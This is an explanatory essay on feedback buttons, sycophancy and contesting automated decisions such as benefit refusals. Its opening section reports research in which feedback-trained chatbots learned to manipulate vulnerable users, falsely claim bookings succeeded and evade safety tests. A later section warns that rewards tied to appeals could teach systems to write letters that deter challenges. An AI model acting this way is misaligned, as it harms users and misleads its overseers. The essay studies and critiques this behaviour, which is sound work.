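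Williams and colleagues built simulated users who would reward harm, so their results show what training does when such users exist, not how common they are. They tested the 2% figure only in the therapy setting. They also accept that a third setting was unrealistic. In it, users who took harmful advice went on to have a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly. Similar behaviour emerged in other models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these are small by current standards.

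Some supporting evidence comes from a study of real people. Williams and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about factual questions and computer code. Those evaluators were outsiders judging the answers. Williams and colleagues argue that users are easier to target, because a chatbot often has a good deal of information about the user who rates it but usually has none about the particular annotator who will judge its answer.

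### Remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety training into each round. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked.

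The second approach was to have another AI model read each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data, whatever their rating. This often helped, but none of the versions tested was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. The filtering model was much better at spotting lies than discouraging remarks about the weather.

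Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also missed most of the harmful behaviour. Models that had learned to manipulate users often scored about the same as they had before training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores did not differ. A general test is unlikely to include the cues that trigger the manipulation. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting flagged conversations of the kind the model was trained on, which usually only the company can do.

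Cursor's engineers had more success with the tricks they found the model using, because they could then correct the scoring rule. They counted broken commands as negative examples and stopped the decline in editing by changing the reward. Once someone had noticed the unnecessary goodbyes, Han and colleagues reduced them by putting less weight on hearts.

### Are ratings the main cause of sycophancy?

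Many researchers blame sycophancy on training from human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically when this should happen. In a simple case of their model, a user states a false belief, and every answer that agrees with her scores d points more than every answer that corrects her. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

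odds after training = odds before training × e^(βd)

Here β measures optimisation pressure. If the model agreed half the time before training, it will agree 73% of the time afterwards when βd is 1, and 88% when βd is 2. If people's judgements favour corrections, d is negative and the same training makes the model more honest. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would rise to just 2.7% with βd at 1, so training changes a model less if it starts out very likely to state the facts.

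Whether d is positive or negative has to be measured, and it seems to depend on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. An AI grader scored how much each answer agreed with the user. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more and subtracted the share in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

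| Collection | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining themselves as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement was modest, and some of it was justified, since people should prefer an answer that agrees with them when they are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims was among users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, which is the closest match to a feedback button. Their overall preference for agreement also rose from 7.8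 to 16.3 points when the stakes were high. These users chose between two answers side by side, so the figures may not apply exactly to a thumbs-down on a single answer.

Optimising for the scores of at least one reward model has made a chatbot less sycophantic. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) asked a chatbot to comment on poems that the user said she liked or disliked. A sycophantic chatbot is more positive about the poems she likes. For each request, they generated up to 32 comments and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, so generating more comments increased the optimisation pressure. Sycophancy rose with this pressure when they used UltraRM, which was trained on both human and AI-generated preferences, but fell when they used Starling-RM, which was trained only on AI-generated preferences.

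Starling-RM may have avoided the problem because no human raters had passed on a preference for agreement. Papadatos and Freedman also suggest that it was too small to learn such a preference. This part of their study used only 100 poems. A chatbot that other researchers had trained with Starling-RM was, if anything, slightly more sycophantic than its predecessor. Papadatos and Freedman used a detector for signs of sycophancy inside the reward model to subtract a penalty from the score, which reduced sycophancy with both reward models.

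Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test after finding that Claude users tended to approve of risky conversations. They used AI models to create 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, such as a moral judgement made on the user's behalf. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers selected the ones that scored highest on a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting by score did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

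This result is better than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest, and it supports the argument that ratings do limited damage when a company combines them with other signals. It is also a little disappointing, because a preference model that favours honesty and harmlessness should have reduced the number of disempowering answers.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the usual explanation. Yang and colleagues ran three tests of sycophancy on three openly documented models after each stage of training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on sample answers, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after preference training. On a test of social flattery, for example, supervised fine-tuning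 raised scores from 41–53% to 75–84%. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may deserve more of the blame than users' preferences.

This is good evidence that removing ratings would not remove sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about feedback buttons, because Yang and colleagues studied models trained on prepared preference datasets, and none of their comparisons added thumbs-up or thumbs-down data from a product's own users. All these results also depend on how researchers define sycophancy. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed the methods for measuring sycophancy and found no study that measured how people perceive it. Some answers that count as sycophantic in a test may strike users as merely polite.

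Most sycophancy probably develops before users give any feedback, but the votes in Chatbot Arena, the heart reactions at Meta and the GPT-4o update all suggest that users' reactions can add to it. This is particularly so when a company gives those reactions a lot of weight and then uses similar ones to decide whether the new model is better.

### People who rate strategically

Some users may rate answers to steer the model rather than to give their honest opinion. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial. They left such examples in the data for their reward model and relied on a separate safety score to limit the effect. Williams and colleagues mention that some users may deliberately reward harmful behaviour, but they did not test this.

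When few users rate messages, an organised group has more influence over the results. If one message in 1,000 receives a heart, a million messages produce 1,000 hearts, and 100 people who gave ten each would double the total. A company could limit the weight of each account's ratings, or look for groups of accounts that rate alike. Either measure might discard the ratings of people who share a real problem.

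Claimants could also organise for a good reason. Suppose a welfare rights group asked everyone whom the housing agency had refused over back pay to press thumbs-down on the chatbot's explanation. In training, their ratings would be indistinguishable from those of pranksters or people who wanted the income limit abolished. Training might change how the chatbot worded the refusal while the agency went on misreading back pay. The group would do better to send the agency a list of the cases and an explanation of the error, which a person could check against the files.

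## Can many ratings together reveal a faulty system?

One refused loan is weak evidence of discrimination, because the lender can usually find a reason for the refusal in the applicant's file. If hundreds of people complain and a surprisingly large share are older women with healthy finances, the lender has much more to explain. None of these women could discover the pattern alone, since each knows only her own result. Revealing such patterns is the best argument for collecting feedback, even if nobody replies to individual reports. But the pattern depends on who chooses to report as well as on whom the system harms.

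### From single reports to an alarm

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to detect such patterns while reports are still arriving. The organisation that collects the reports first divides everyone the system affects into groups, such as women aged 25 to 34, and works out each group's share of that population. It then chooses a limit, β, and tests whether any group's share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants and β is 2, the organisation looks for evidence that more than 20% of reports come from that group.

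A run of reports from one group can happen by chance, and someone who checks dozens of groups after every report will sooner or later see one. The test therefore has to allow for constant checking. One version works like a series of bets. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets that the next report will come from that group. After each report, her money changes as follows:

new amount = old amount × [1 + λ(x − βμ)]

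Here μ is the group's share of the population, x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. If μ is 10%, β is 2 and she makes the largest possible bet (λ = 1), her money grows by 80% when a report comes from the group and shrinks by 20% when it doesn't. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, she breaks even on average (0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1). If half of them do, her money grows by 44% with every two reports.

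The alarm goes off when a gambler's winnings would be very unlikely if her group were within the limit. With 29 groups and an accepted 10% risk of any false alarm, she must reach £290 (29 ÷ 0.1). In the example, that would take about 31 reports if half came from her group. The 10% guarantee holds however long the reports continue, but it covers only the claim that the group is over-represented among the reports.

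### When does an alarm mean harm?

To conclude that the system harms the group more often, the organisation must also assume a limit on how much the group over-reports compared with the whole population. Dai and colleagues assume that the ratio of reports to harmful events is at most b times as high in the group as in the population. An alarm then means that the group's rate of harm is at least β ÷ b times the average. For example, if the group over-reports by at most 25%, b is 1.25, and a group that supplies at least 1.75 times its expected share of reports must suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

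An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. An agency makes 5,000 decisions about people in group A and 5,000 about people in group B. For simplicity, only people who received wrong decisions report them.

| | Wrong decisions | Share who report | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors: group A | 250 | 10% | 25 | 33% |
| Equal errors: group B | 250 | 20% | 50 | 67% |
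| Unequal errors: group A | 250 | 20% | 50 | 50% |
| Unequal errors: group B | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50% |

If errors are equal but people in B report twice as often, B supplies 1.33 times its expected share of reports. Because this exceeds a β of 1.2, the test would falsely signal discrimination once enough reports had arrived, and collecting more would only increase the agency's confidence in the false result. If B has twice as many errors but its members report half as often, the reports split evenly and don't show the disparity.

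The agency could avoid both mistakes if it knew the reporting rates. With equal errors, B's ratio of reports to errors is 1.33 times the average. Dividing B's over-representation of 1.33 by that figure gives 1, which means no disparity. With unequal errors, B's ratio is 0.75 times the average. Dividing B's representation of 1 by 0.75 gives 1.33, which matches its error rate of 10% against 7.5% overall. Missing a real disparity is probably the greater danger in practice, because people with less education or money are often less likely to complain.

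Some comparisons need weaker assumptions. Dai and colleagues point out that a group need not be demographic, and could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine. A company could similarly compare two versions of a chatbot. If it assigns users to the versions at random, people who rarely press thumbs-down will be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in ratings probably reflects a difference between the versions that users noticed. Even ratings alone can work well for detecting faults that users can see.

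### Vaccine reports and mortgage refusals

Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which the US health agencies CDC and FDA run jointly. They fed in reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they had arrived. The test covered 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set to 2, the betting version flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Later research confirmed that young men faced the greatest increase in risk.

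This is an impressive result from so few reports, but the researchers already knew which side effect to look for. In early 2021, an official would have had to pick myocarditis out of many other symptoms. Dai and colleagues note that doctors' published case studies might have suggested it. An official who instead tested hundreds of symptoms at once would have needed a stricter threshold and therefore more reports.

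The second trial is closer to an AI decision. It used real 2019 data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants at three large US lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite having a healthy level of debt relative to income. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated one. In one simulation, refused applicants with healthy finances were most likely to report. In another, everyone who was refused reported, and in a third, those with the worst finances were most likely to report.

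With β at 1.2, the betting version raised its first alarm after an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on the simulation. The groups it flagged first had a true rate of harm 1.65 to 1.70 times the average, so it found real disparities even when many reports came from people the lender might reasonably have refused. A faster but less rigorous version did worse. In one setting where most reports were unjustified, the groups it flagged first had an average rate of harm only 1.05 times the population's.

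In all three simulations, however, refused applicants with the same level of debt were equally likely to report, regardless of their race, sex or age. The simulations therefore left out the problem in the invented example, where one group is more willing to complain than another.

### Measuring silence

New York's 311 service, which residents use to report potholes, fallen trees and similar problems, is a good setting for studying this issue. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few fallen trees, or it may have many that nobody reports. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeated reports of the same incident to distinguish these cases.

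The first report establishes that a tree has fallen. Further reports before an inspector arrives then show how readily people in that area report. In the simplest version of the method:

reporting rate = further reports ÷ days between the first report and the inspection

Suppose ten fallen trees each wait ten days for an inspector and receive 20 further reports in total during that time. That is 20 reports over 100 days of waiting, or 0.2 reports a day for each tree. If reports arrive independently at a steady rate, the first one comes an average of five days (1 ÷ 0.2) after a tree falls, a delay the city could not otherwise see.

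Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to 223,416 requests about street trees. They estimated that residents took an average of 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others, and richer, whiter and better-educated neighbourhoods tended to be quicker. New York's parks department was considering inspecting more often in areas that report less.

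The method depends on several people independently finding the same problem. Liu and colleagues warn that it does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. The same applies to a refusal of housing benefit. Usually only the claimant and perhaps her household know about it, and a second complaint from her would not be independent of the first. The method could work better for software bugs, which many users encounter separately, and perhaps for a chatbot that gives thousands of people the same wrong answer.

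Another approach uses similar cases to look for unreported problems. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (2023) applies it to street floods in New York, where an area with no reports may still have flooded if people reported floods in neighboring areas. A benefits agency has no equivalent map of its claims, but it could look for refused claims that resemble the ones people have complained about.

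Inspections that don't depend on reports are a more direct check. In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks*, Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) combined 9.6 million New York reports with about a million government inspections. They removed inspections that were probably prompted by complaints. For rats, for example, they kept the scheduled block-by-block inspections. Predictions from a model trained on both sources correlated 5.3 times as strongly with inspectors' findings as predictions from a model trained on reports alone. The researchers also found that higher-income neighbourhoods reported more when conditions were equally bad. They cite a study from Washington, D.C., in which residents' reports of rats did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

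For decisions about people, the equivalent is a random audit of cases that nobody challenged. In the invented example with unequal errors, each group has 4,950 unreported decisions, of which 200 are wrong in group A and 450 in group B. If staff checked 500 from each group, they would find about 20 errors in A and 45 in B, a difference too large to be explained by chance. They could then estimate the total number of unreported errors in each group and calculate that people in A report about 20% of errors and people in B about 10%. The agency could use those rates to interpret future reports correctly as long as they stayed roughly the same.

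An audit finds only the errors that reviewers can recognise. If a file shows one large payment from an employer but does not identify it as back pay, a reviewer might make the same mistake as the system. Staff would need to ask some claimants about such payments. They could do this by surveying people who did not report an error, and could also ask whether they noticed a problem, knew how to object, or thought objecting was pointless. Answers would be less useful from people who still did not know the decision was wrong, so surveys work best alongside audits.

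### What do fuller reports make possible?

VAERS and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) complaint database both collect very many reports from the public, but they differ in what happens to those reports next.

A VAERS report gives the vaccine, the adverse event, and the person's age and sex. Patients can report voluntarily, but manufacturers and health professionals must report some events, so the system does not rely only on voluntary reports. Officials also have separate figures on how many people in each age group have had a vaccine. A bare thumbs-down provides none of this information. If the company also separates ratings from users' accounts, as Anthropic does, it will have a harder time discovering that one group is having a worse experience.

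*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes the main purpose of VAERS as finding patterns across reports. The CDC and FDA look for adverse events that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine. They can then collect more data and warn the public. An unusual number of reports leads to an investigation, which has to establish whether the vaccine is responsible.

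The CFPB handles complaints individually, forwarding them to the companies concerned, which have to respond. It received about 6.6 million complaints in 2025 and sent 90% of them to companies (CFPB, 2026). Companies answered more than 99% in time, according to ABA Banking Journal (2026), and closed about 5.4 million with an explanation or some form of relief. An explanation may leave the customer no better off, and WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports that consumer advocates and former staff doubted how satisfied complainants would be. Still, a reply from the company responsible is much more than a user gets for clicking a thumbs-down button.

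The complaints' collective effect is less clear. Dai and colleagues write that, as far as they know, insights from the database have not led to enforcement or legislation. But CFPB's *How we share complaint data* lists supervising companies, enforcing the law and writing rules among the uses of complaints, and the bureau also passes them to other state and federal agencies. Both accounts could be accurate if complaints support investigations that begin for other reasons. Either way, the company must answer the individual customer, but it can do so without looking for others with the same problem.

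The database has also become harder to interpret as it has grown. Complaints about credit reports rose from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. The CFPB blames credit repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints for people, among other causes, and says it cannot rely on the data to reflect consumers' actual experiences. But some of the growth was probably justified, because the three main credit reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with relief other than money, such as correcting a record, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That comparison is also uncertain, because companies had interpreted the category differently.

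On 14 August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing consumers' written accounts and the charts that summarised complaints. It argued that the accounts were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that publishing them harmed companies' reputations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026) explains that the database remains because the Dodd-Frank Act requires it. The bureau still collects complaints, monitors companies' responses and shares information with other agencies. It has moved the accounts it had already published to an online reading room. The bureau's future is a little more secure since a federal court ruled that it must remain lawfully funded, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026).

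The bureau is right that complaints are a poor way to estimate how often a company breaks the law, but investigators can use written accounts to work out what to look for. In *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, Jacobs (2026) describes repeatedly using them as a reporter to find larger problems. In National Consumer Law Center's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database*, critics argue that the public has lost information it could use to hold companies to account. Withholding the text doesn't make the remaining data more representative, and it makes outsiders less likely to notice a pattern that the bureau has missed or ignored.

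### A proposal for AI systems

In June 2025 Dai and colleagues proposed applying this approach to AI, calling it "aggregated individual reporting", and revised the proposal in June 2026. People would report specific experiences with a particular AI system. An organisation would analyse the reports over time and act if they revealed a problem. Unlike an ordinary feedback button, the reporting system would be open to everyone the AI system affects, including a loan applicant who has never used the lender's software.

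The proposal differs from most existing ways of collecting reports of problems with AI. Public incident databases mainly record news events involving many different systems, which makes it hard to learn how any one system behaves. Companies that pay people to find flaws usually fix them one at a time. Chatbot Arena collects votes from the public, but mainly to rank models.

Dai and colleagues consider three possible organisers. The company that makes the AI system knows most about it and can change it directly, but can also keep embarrassing findings to itself. A customer, such as a hospital, can change how its staff use the system and press the supplier for improvements. A government agency or charity is more independent, but may lack data, money and any power to change the system. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a now-defunct browser extension for checking Uber drivers' pay.

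The 2026 revision still identifies no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI, though companies may run private ones. Its nearest example is a study of an AI tool that writes notes of doctors' appointments. Clinicians left written comments about the tool's mistakes. Researchers grouped the comments by subject afterwards, rather than as they arrived, and found kinds of error that might endanger patients. This is a promising start, but the comments came from the clinicians who used the tool, not from the patients in the notes.

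There is better evidence that collective data can put pressure on a company from outside. FairFare, a tool that gathers data on ride-hailing drivers' earnings, helped drivers organise and, according to Dai and colleagues, directly influenced legislation. An earlier Mozilla project collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

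Social media sometimes does the same job informally, as when users' posts about flattery helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update. Dai and colleagues point out that social media favours faults that are funny or shocking enough to share. They contrast the GPT-4o case with Reddit reports of people developing spiritual delusions after long conversations with ChatGPT, which drew no comparable public response. They suggest Reddit was worse at showing how many people had the same problem, but acknowledge that the delusions were probably also harder to fix.

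A formal system would not depend on what people like to share, but organised groups could still flood it with false reports. A clear finding would not guarantee action either, as Robodebt showed.

### What the person already harmed can gain

A pattern can give someone evidence she could not have collected alone. A rejected applicant who learns that a lender refuses people like her unusually often has a reason to ask for a review, and perhaps to join others in a lawsuit. But the pattern rarely proves that her own refusal was wrong. In the invented example with unequal errors, group B's error rate is twice group A's, yet 90% of decisions about people in B are correct. Under Huang and Grote's distinction, such a pattern could be enough to trigger a review but not to overturn a decision.

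*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people challenged AI systems through complaints, lawsuits, protests and other means. The researchers distinguish these challenges from ordinary user feedback because the challengers made explicit demands of someone who could be expected to answer. Some challengers won compensation or another individual remedy, some got the system or a policy changed, and others achieved little. Success was often partial or reversible. The researchers chose well-documented cases, many of them prominent, so the results do not show how often challenges succeed. They recommend shared tools that connect isolated challengers, and continued pressure after an apparent victory to make sure the promised change happens.

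Collective evidence helps most when it points to a specific mistake that the organisation can search its files for. Suppose enough people tell the housing benefit agency that its system treats back pay as regular income. The agency could find every refusal that followed an unusually large payment from an employer, ask those claimants about it, and pay what it owes from the date they first qualified. This would help people who never complained or noticed the error, which an individual appeal normally cannot do. But if the agency corrects the system only for new claims, the woman who reported the fault still won't have enough money for her rent.

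## What would turn a feedback button into a real way to contest a decision?

Pressing a feedback button can start a real challenge if the organisation links the press to a particular decision and accepts duties that a rating doesn't create. Most of the work comes afterwards, when someone has to review the decision and correct it.

### The same refusal with a different button

Suppose the housing benefit agency keeps the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for comments on its chatbot, and adds an "Ask us to decide again" button to its refusal notices and to any chatbot message about a refusal. When the woman with the back pay presses the new button, the agency opens a case under her claim number, which it wouldn't do for a thumbs-down. The agency also treats that day as the date of her appeal, so she won't miss the time limit while she looks for her payslips.

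Of the eight tests, this meets the one for notice, because the button tells the claimant that she can challenge the decision. It also meets most of the one for accessibility. Some claimants never use the website, so the agency prints the same offer and a phone number on its paper letters. Lyons and colleagues point out that designers must also decide who has "standing", the right to appeal. Here, the claimant or someone she authorises to act for her can appeal.

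She immediately gets a receipt with a case number, the agency's deadline for answering, and the reasons for the refusal: "Your employer paid you £5,400 on 28 March. We counted this as your normal monthly income. The limit is £1,900." A link opens the rest of her file. A rating gives her none of this. She can now see the mistake from the reasons and her file.

The form then asks what is wrong. She can say that a fact is incorrect, that something is missing, that the agency misapplied a rule, or that she has another objection. She can also type an explanation or ask for a call. She writes that the £5,400 was four months of unpaid wages, at £1,350 a month, and attaches photographs of her payslips. None of the eight tests specifically covers hearing her side, but they achieve little without it, because a reviewer with no new facts would be looking at the same file that led the system to the wrong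 decision.

A staff member who had no part in the original decision takes the case and rings her if anything is unclear. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on making AI systems open to challenge, warns that a human reviewer may be a poor safeguard without the authority to change the decision, or with only the information the AI system provided. This reviewer has that authority and also has the payslips. The review therefore meets the test of power to change the outcome, but only partly meets the test of independence, because the reviewer still works for the agency.

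The deadline needs a consequence, or the agency could just wait. In the challenges that Pi and colleagues studied, institutions' tactics included delaying, denying responsibility and restricting people's ways to object. If this agency does not decide within 14 days, the case goes automatically to the tribunal. Urgent cases could have a shorter limit. Some American health insurers must decide urgent requests for treatment within 72 hours and standard ones within seven days, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs.

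The reviewer agrees with the woman. The agency pays her from the date she first qualified, corrects every copy of the income figure, and records that back pay caused the mistake. Someone who can change the system then looks for other refusals with the same cause, which meets the test of learning lessons for later decisions.

If the reviewer had refused her again, a second button would have sent the whole file to the tribunal, giving her an independent reviewer, which the agency cannot provide. Most British disability benefit claimants give up after a failed internal review. Some are probably right to stop, but nobody should have to give up because they cannot face explaining everything again.

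### What people say they need

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. The interviews were about a system Amsterdam proposed in 2019 to help detect illegal holiday rentals. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, the system would estimate the probability that someone was renting it out illegally, and civil servants would decide whether to investigate. The city had not used the system by January 2024, because the pandemic had delayed data collection.

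Each participant read an invented letter from the city where their property was. It accused them of renting illegally, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750, and gave them six weeks to object by phone. They then read about the system and saw the factors behind their supposed risk score, such as "Street code +3.87".

All the participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and they could not find out from the list of factors. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one participant said. They wanted to know which rule they had supposedly broken and what the evidence was. The sentence about the £5,400 gives the housing benefit claimant that kind of reason, but "Income +3.1" would not.

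Participants who knew little about AI were mostly uninterested in how the system worked because they did not see how the information would help them object. Those who knew more asked about privacy and biased data, and those with experience of AI fairness also wanted to question how the developers had built the model. An agency could meet these different needs by giving the reason for a decision first and linking to the technical details.

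The participants generally preferred a human reviewer, and many also wanted an independent third party. One asked for "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". Participants thought they could dispute their own cases alone, but that it would be more realistic to challenge the system itself as a group. Alfrink and colleagues suggest publishing appeal cases so that people can compare their treatment and find others in the same position. An agency would need to remove personal details before publishing them.

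Even a redesigned button would rely on citizens to report an AI system's mistakes, and participants agreed that correcting those mistakes should not be the citizen's job. A few wanted compensation for their time if the system had wrongly flagged them. One thought employees should challenge the AI's result before sending the letter. Another suggested that the city should first contact the person and discuss its reasons, then stop the system from flagging her again if it was wrong.

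Harvard CRCS similarly proposes that an algorithm should ask for more information when a case is close to the line between approval and refusal. That rule would not have helped the housing benefit claimant, because £5,400 is far above £1,900. A better rule in her case would be to ask when a payment is much larger than the previous ones, since a single question before the refusal could have made her appeal unnecessary.

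All the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and none faced a real penalty. A few admitted that, outside the interview, they would not have read the information about the system. The study therefore probably overstates how much people want technical detail and understates how much help they need.

### Someone to help

The housing assistance interviews described earlier give a better idea of that help. *Understanding Contestability on the Margins* (Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman in the Boston area, an immigrant from El Salvador, whose application for priority status was refused by the housing authority. She didn't want to appeal because she didn't like to "stir up trouble" and was grateful to be allowed to live in the country. A case manager guided her through an appeal, and she won. She told the researchers that she still didn't understand why the authority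 had refused her.

Case managers also kept track of deadlines, because applicants generally had only 10 days to respond to the housing authority. One case manager noticed that staff were asking for information that state rules did not require. An undocumented immigrant unable to provide it could have lost her application.

In the Indian villages, local charity workers accompanied applicants to meetings with officials. Several women said that, unlike educated people, "we can't speak well or courageously". Families sometimes wrote joint letters, but they still feared retaliation. Residents of one village said a local leader had pushed them down the list for government housing because they had not supported him in an election. A button would not remove that fear, because the officials would still know who pressed it.

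The redesigned channel should therefore offer the woman help and, if she accepts, have an adviser call her. Harvard CRCS recommends this kind of active offer over simply listing contact details. With her permission, the adviser could see the file and reply for her. The agency or the government would have to fund enough advisers to handle the calls, without controlling what they say.

### Keeping challenges out of the reward signal

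An agency with thousands of reviewed cases may want to train its AI system on them. Alfrink and colleagues mention proposals to connect people's challenges to the reward functions used in training. This is risky if the system gets a better score whenever fewer people challenge its decisions or win their challenges.

Suppose the agency penalises the system each time a reviewer overturns one of its decisions. The average penalty for a wrong refusal is then:

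Average penalty = P(the person appeals) × P(the reviewer overturns the refusal)

In an earlier example, 30% of well-educated people and 5% of less educated people objected when an agency wrongly refused them. If reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong refusals they see, the average penalty for a wrong refusal is 0.24 for a well-educated claimant and 0.04 for a less educated one. Training would therefore penalize the same mistake six times as heavily when it affected the well-educated claimant. It would also barely discourage overpayments, because few people appeal against getting too much money. Like training on ratings, it could reward vague or soothing letters that put people off appealing.

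So the number of challenges and the overturn rate should not be part of the reward signal. They should not be part of managers' performance targets either, since a manager can discourage appeals too.

Engineers can still learn a lot from the cases because a reviewed case, unlike a thumbs-down, comes with a corrected answer and the cause of the error. They could turn the woman's case into a test that every new version of the system must pass, or change the rule for large payments directly. They could also train the system on corrected decisions, as long as they add checked decisions from a random audit so that the examples don't come only from people who object. The system would learn from what reviewers found to be correct and would not be rewarded for avoiding complaints.

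### Can an organisation afford to review every objection?

The answer depends on what people are objecting to. Suppose a popular chatbot gives a billion answers a day and users press thumbs-down on 0.3% of them. Reviewing those 3 million answers at five minutes each would take 250,000 hours a day, or more than 31,000 people working eight-hour days. No company is likely to pay for that, and most of the answers would not be worth reviewing.

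A benefits agency, by contrast, could review every report. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, a button that doubled reporting produced 230 reports, of which 40 were justified. If each review takes an hour, one person could finish them in about six weeks. That is just under six hours of work for each wrong decision corrected, which is modest when the mistake could make someone lose her home.

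Organisations can therefore sort objections by the type of decision and what the person stands to lose:

| What the person objects to | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| The style or usefulness of a chatbot's answer | Counts the ratings and reads a sample |
| A chatbot's statement about rights, money or a deadline | Checks the statement and sends the person a correction if it was wrong |
| A decision with small, easily reversible effects | Has a caseworker correct the facts and decide again |
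| A decision that threatens someone's home, income or medical care | Has a senior reviewer speak to the person, and suspends the decision where possible |

The sorting should not depend on how well the person writes or on an AI system's prediction of whether she will win. That prediction would be based on past cases, which would leave out people who rarely appealed.

Organisations may hope to pay for reviews with the money they save by automating the first decision. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, cite a 2024 survey in which 84% of large American insurers in 16 states used AI for some purpose. One hope, they write, is that human reviewers will have more time for complex cases. Yurrita and colleagues warn that the savings may not cover the reviews, because a faulty system can harm many people at once. They argue that an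 agency that cannot give people a meaningful hearing may have to stop using the AI system. That seems right for decisions about housing or income, since an agency that can't afford to correct its mistakes has not really made the service cheaper.

### Floods, abuse and deferential reviewers

An easy channel may attract huge numbers of challenges, as the US consumer bureau's complaint database did. But the redesigned button is attached to a particular decision, so pranksters who haven't received one can't use it. If the agency allows only one open case per decision, there can't be more open cases than decisions. If thousands of people challenge the same kind of refusal in one week, the system may well have broken, and the agency can deal with their cases together.

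Some people will still challenge decisions they know are correct. Yurrita and colleagues mention research on automatically detecting insincere challenges, which might save reviewers time. But a detector's mistake would deny someone a review they were entitled to. It is safer to have a human reviewer close hopeless cases with a short explanation, and to still allow an appeal to the tribunal.

A more serious danger is that reviewers accept the system's answer out of habit or because it is quicker. Caseworkers using the Avola benefits tool may have to justify every departure from its recommendations, which would give them a reason to agree. The agency could require the same written explanation for agreeing. It could also hide the system's answer until the reviewer has worked out the woman's income from her payslips, and occasionally add a file with a known mistake to see whether reviewers catch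 it. Human reviewers can also be biased and make a decision worse, so Alfrink and colleagues recommend comparing their performance with that of the automated procedure.

Even a careful human reviewer may favour people who are good at arguing. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people prefer human reviewers because they expect humans to be easier to influence. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. If humans are easier to influence, confident claimants will gain the most from human review.

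Asking everyone the same questions or offering an adviser would reduce this advantage. Searching for other cases of the same mistake, as the agency did over back pay, would help most, but it cannot correct a decision that depends on how a reviewer judges one person's circumstances.

### Appeals drafted by AI

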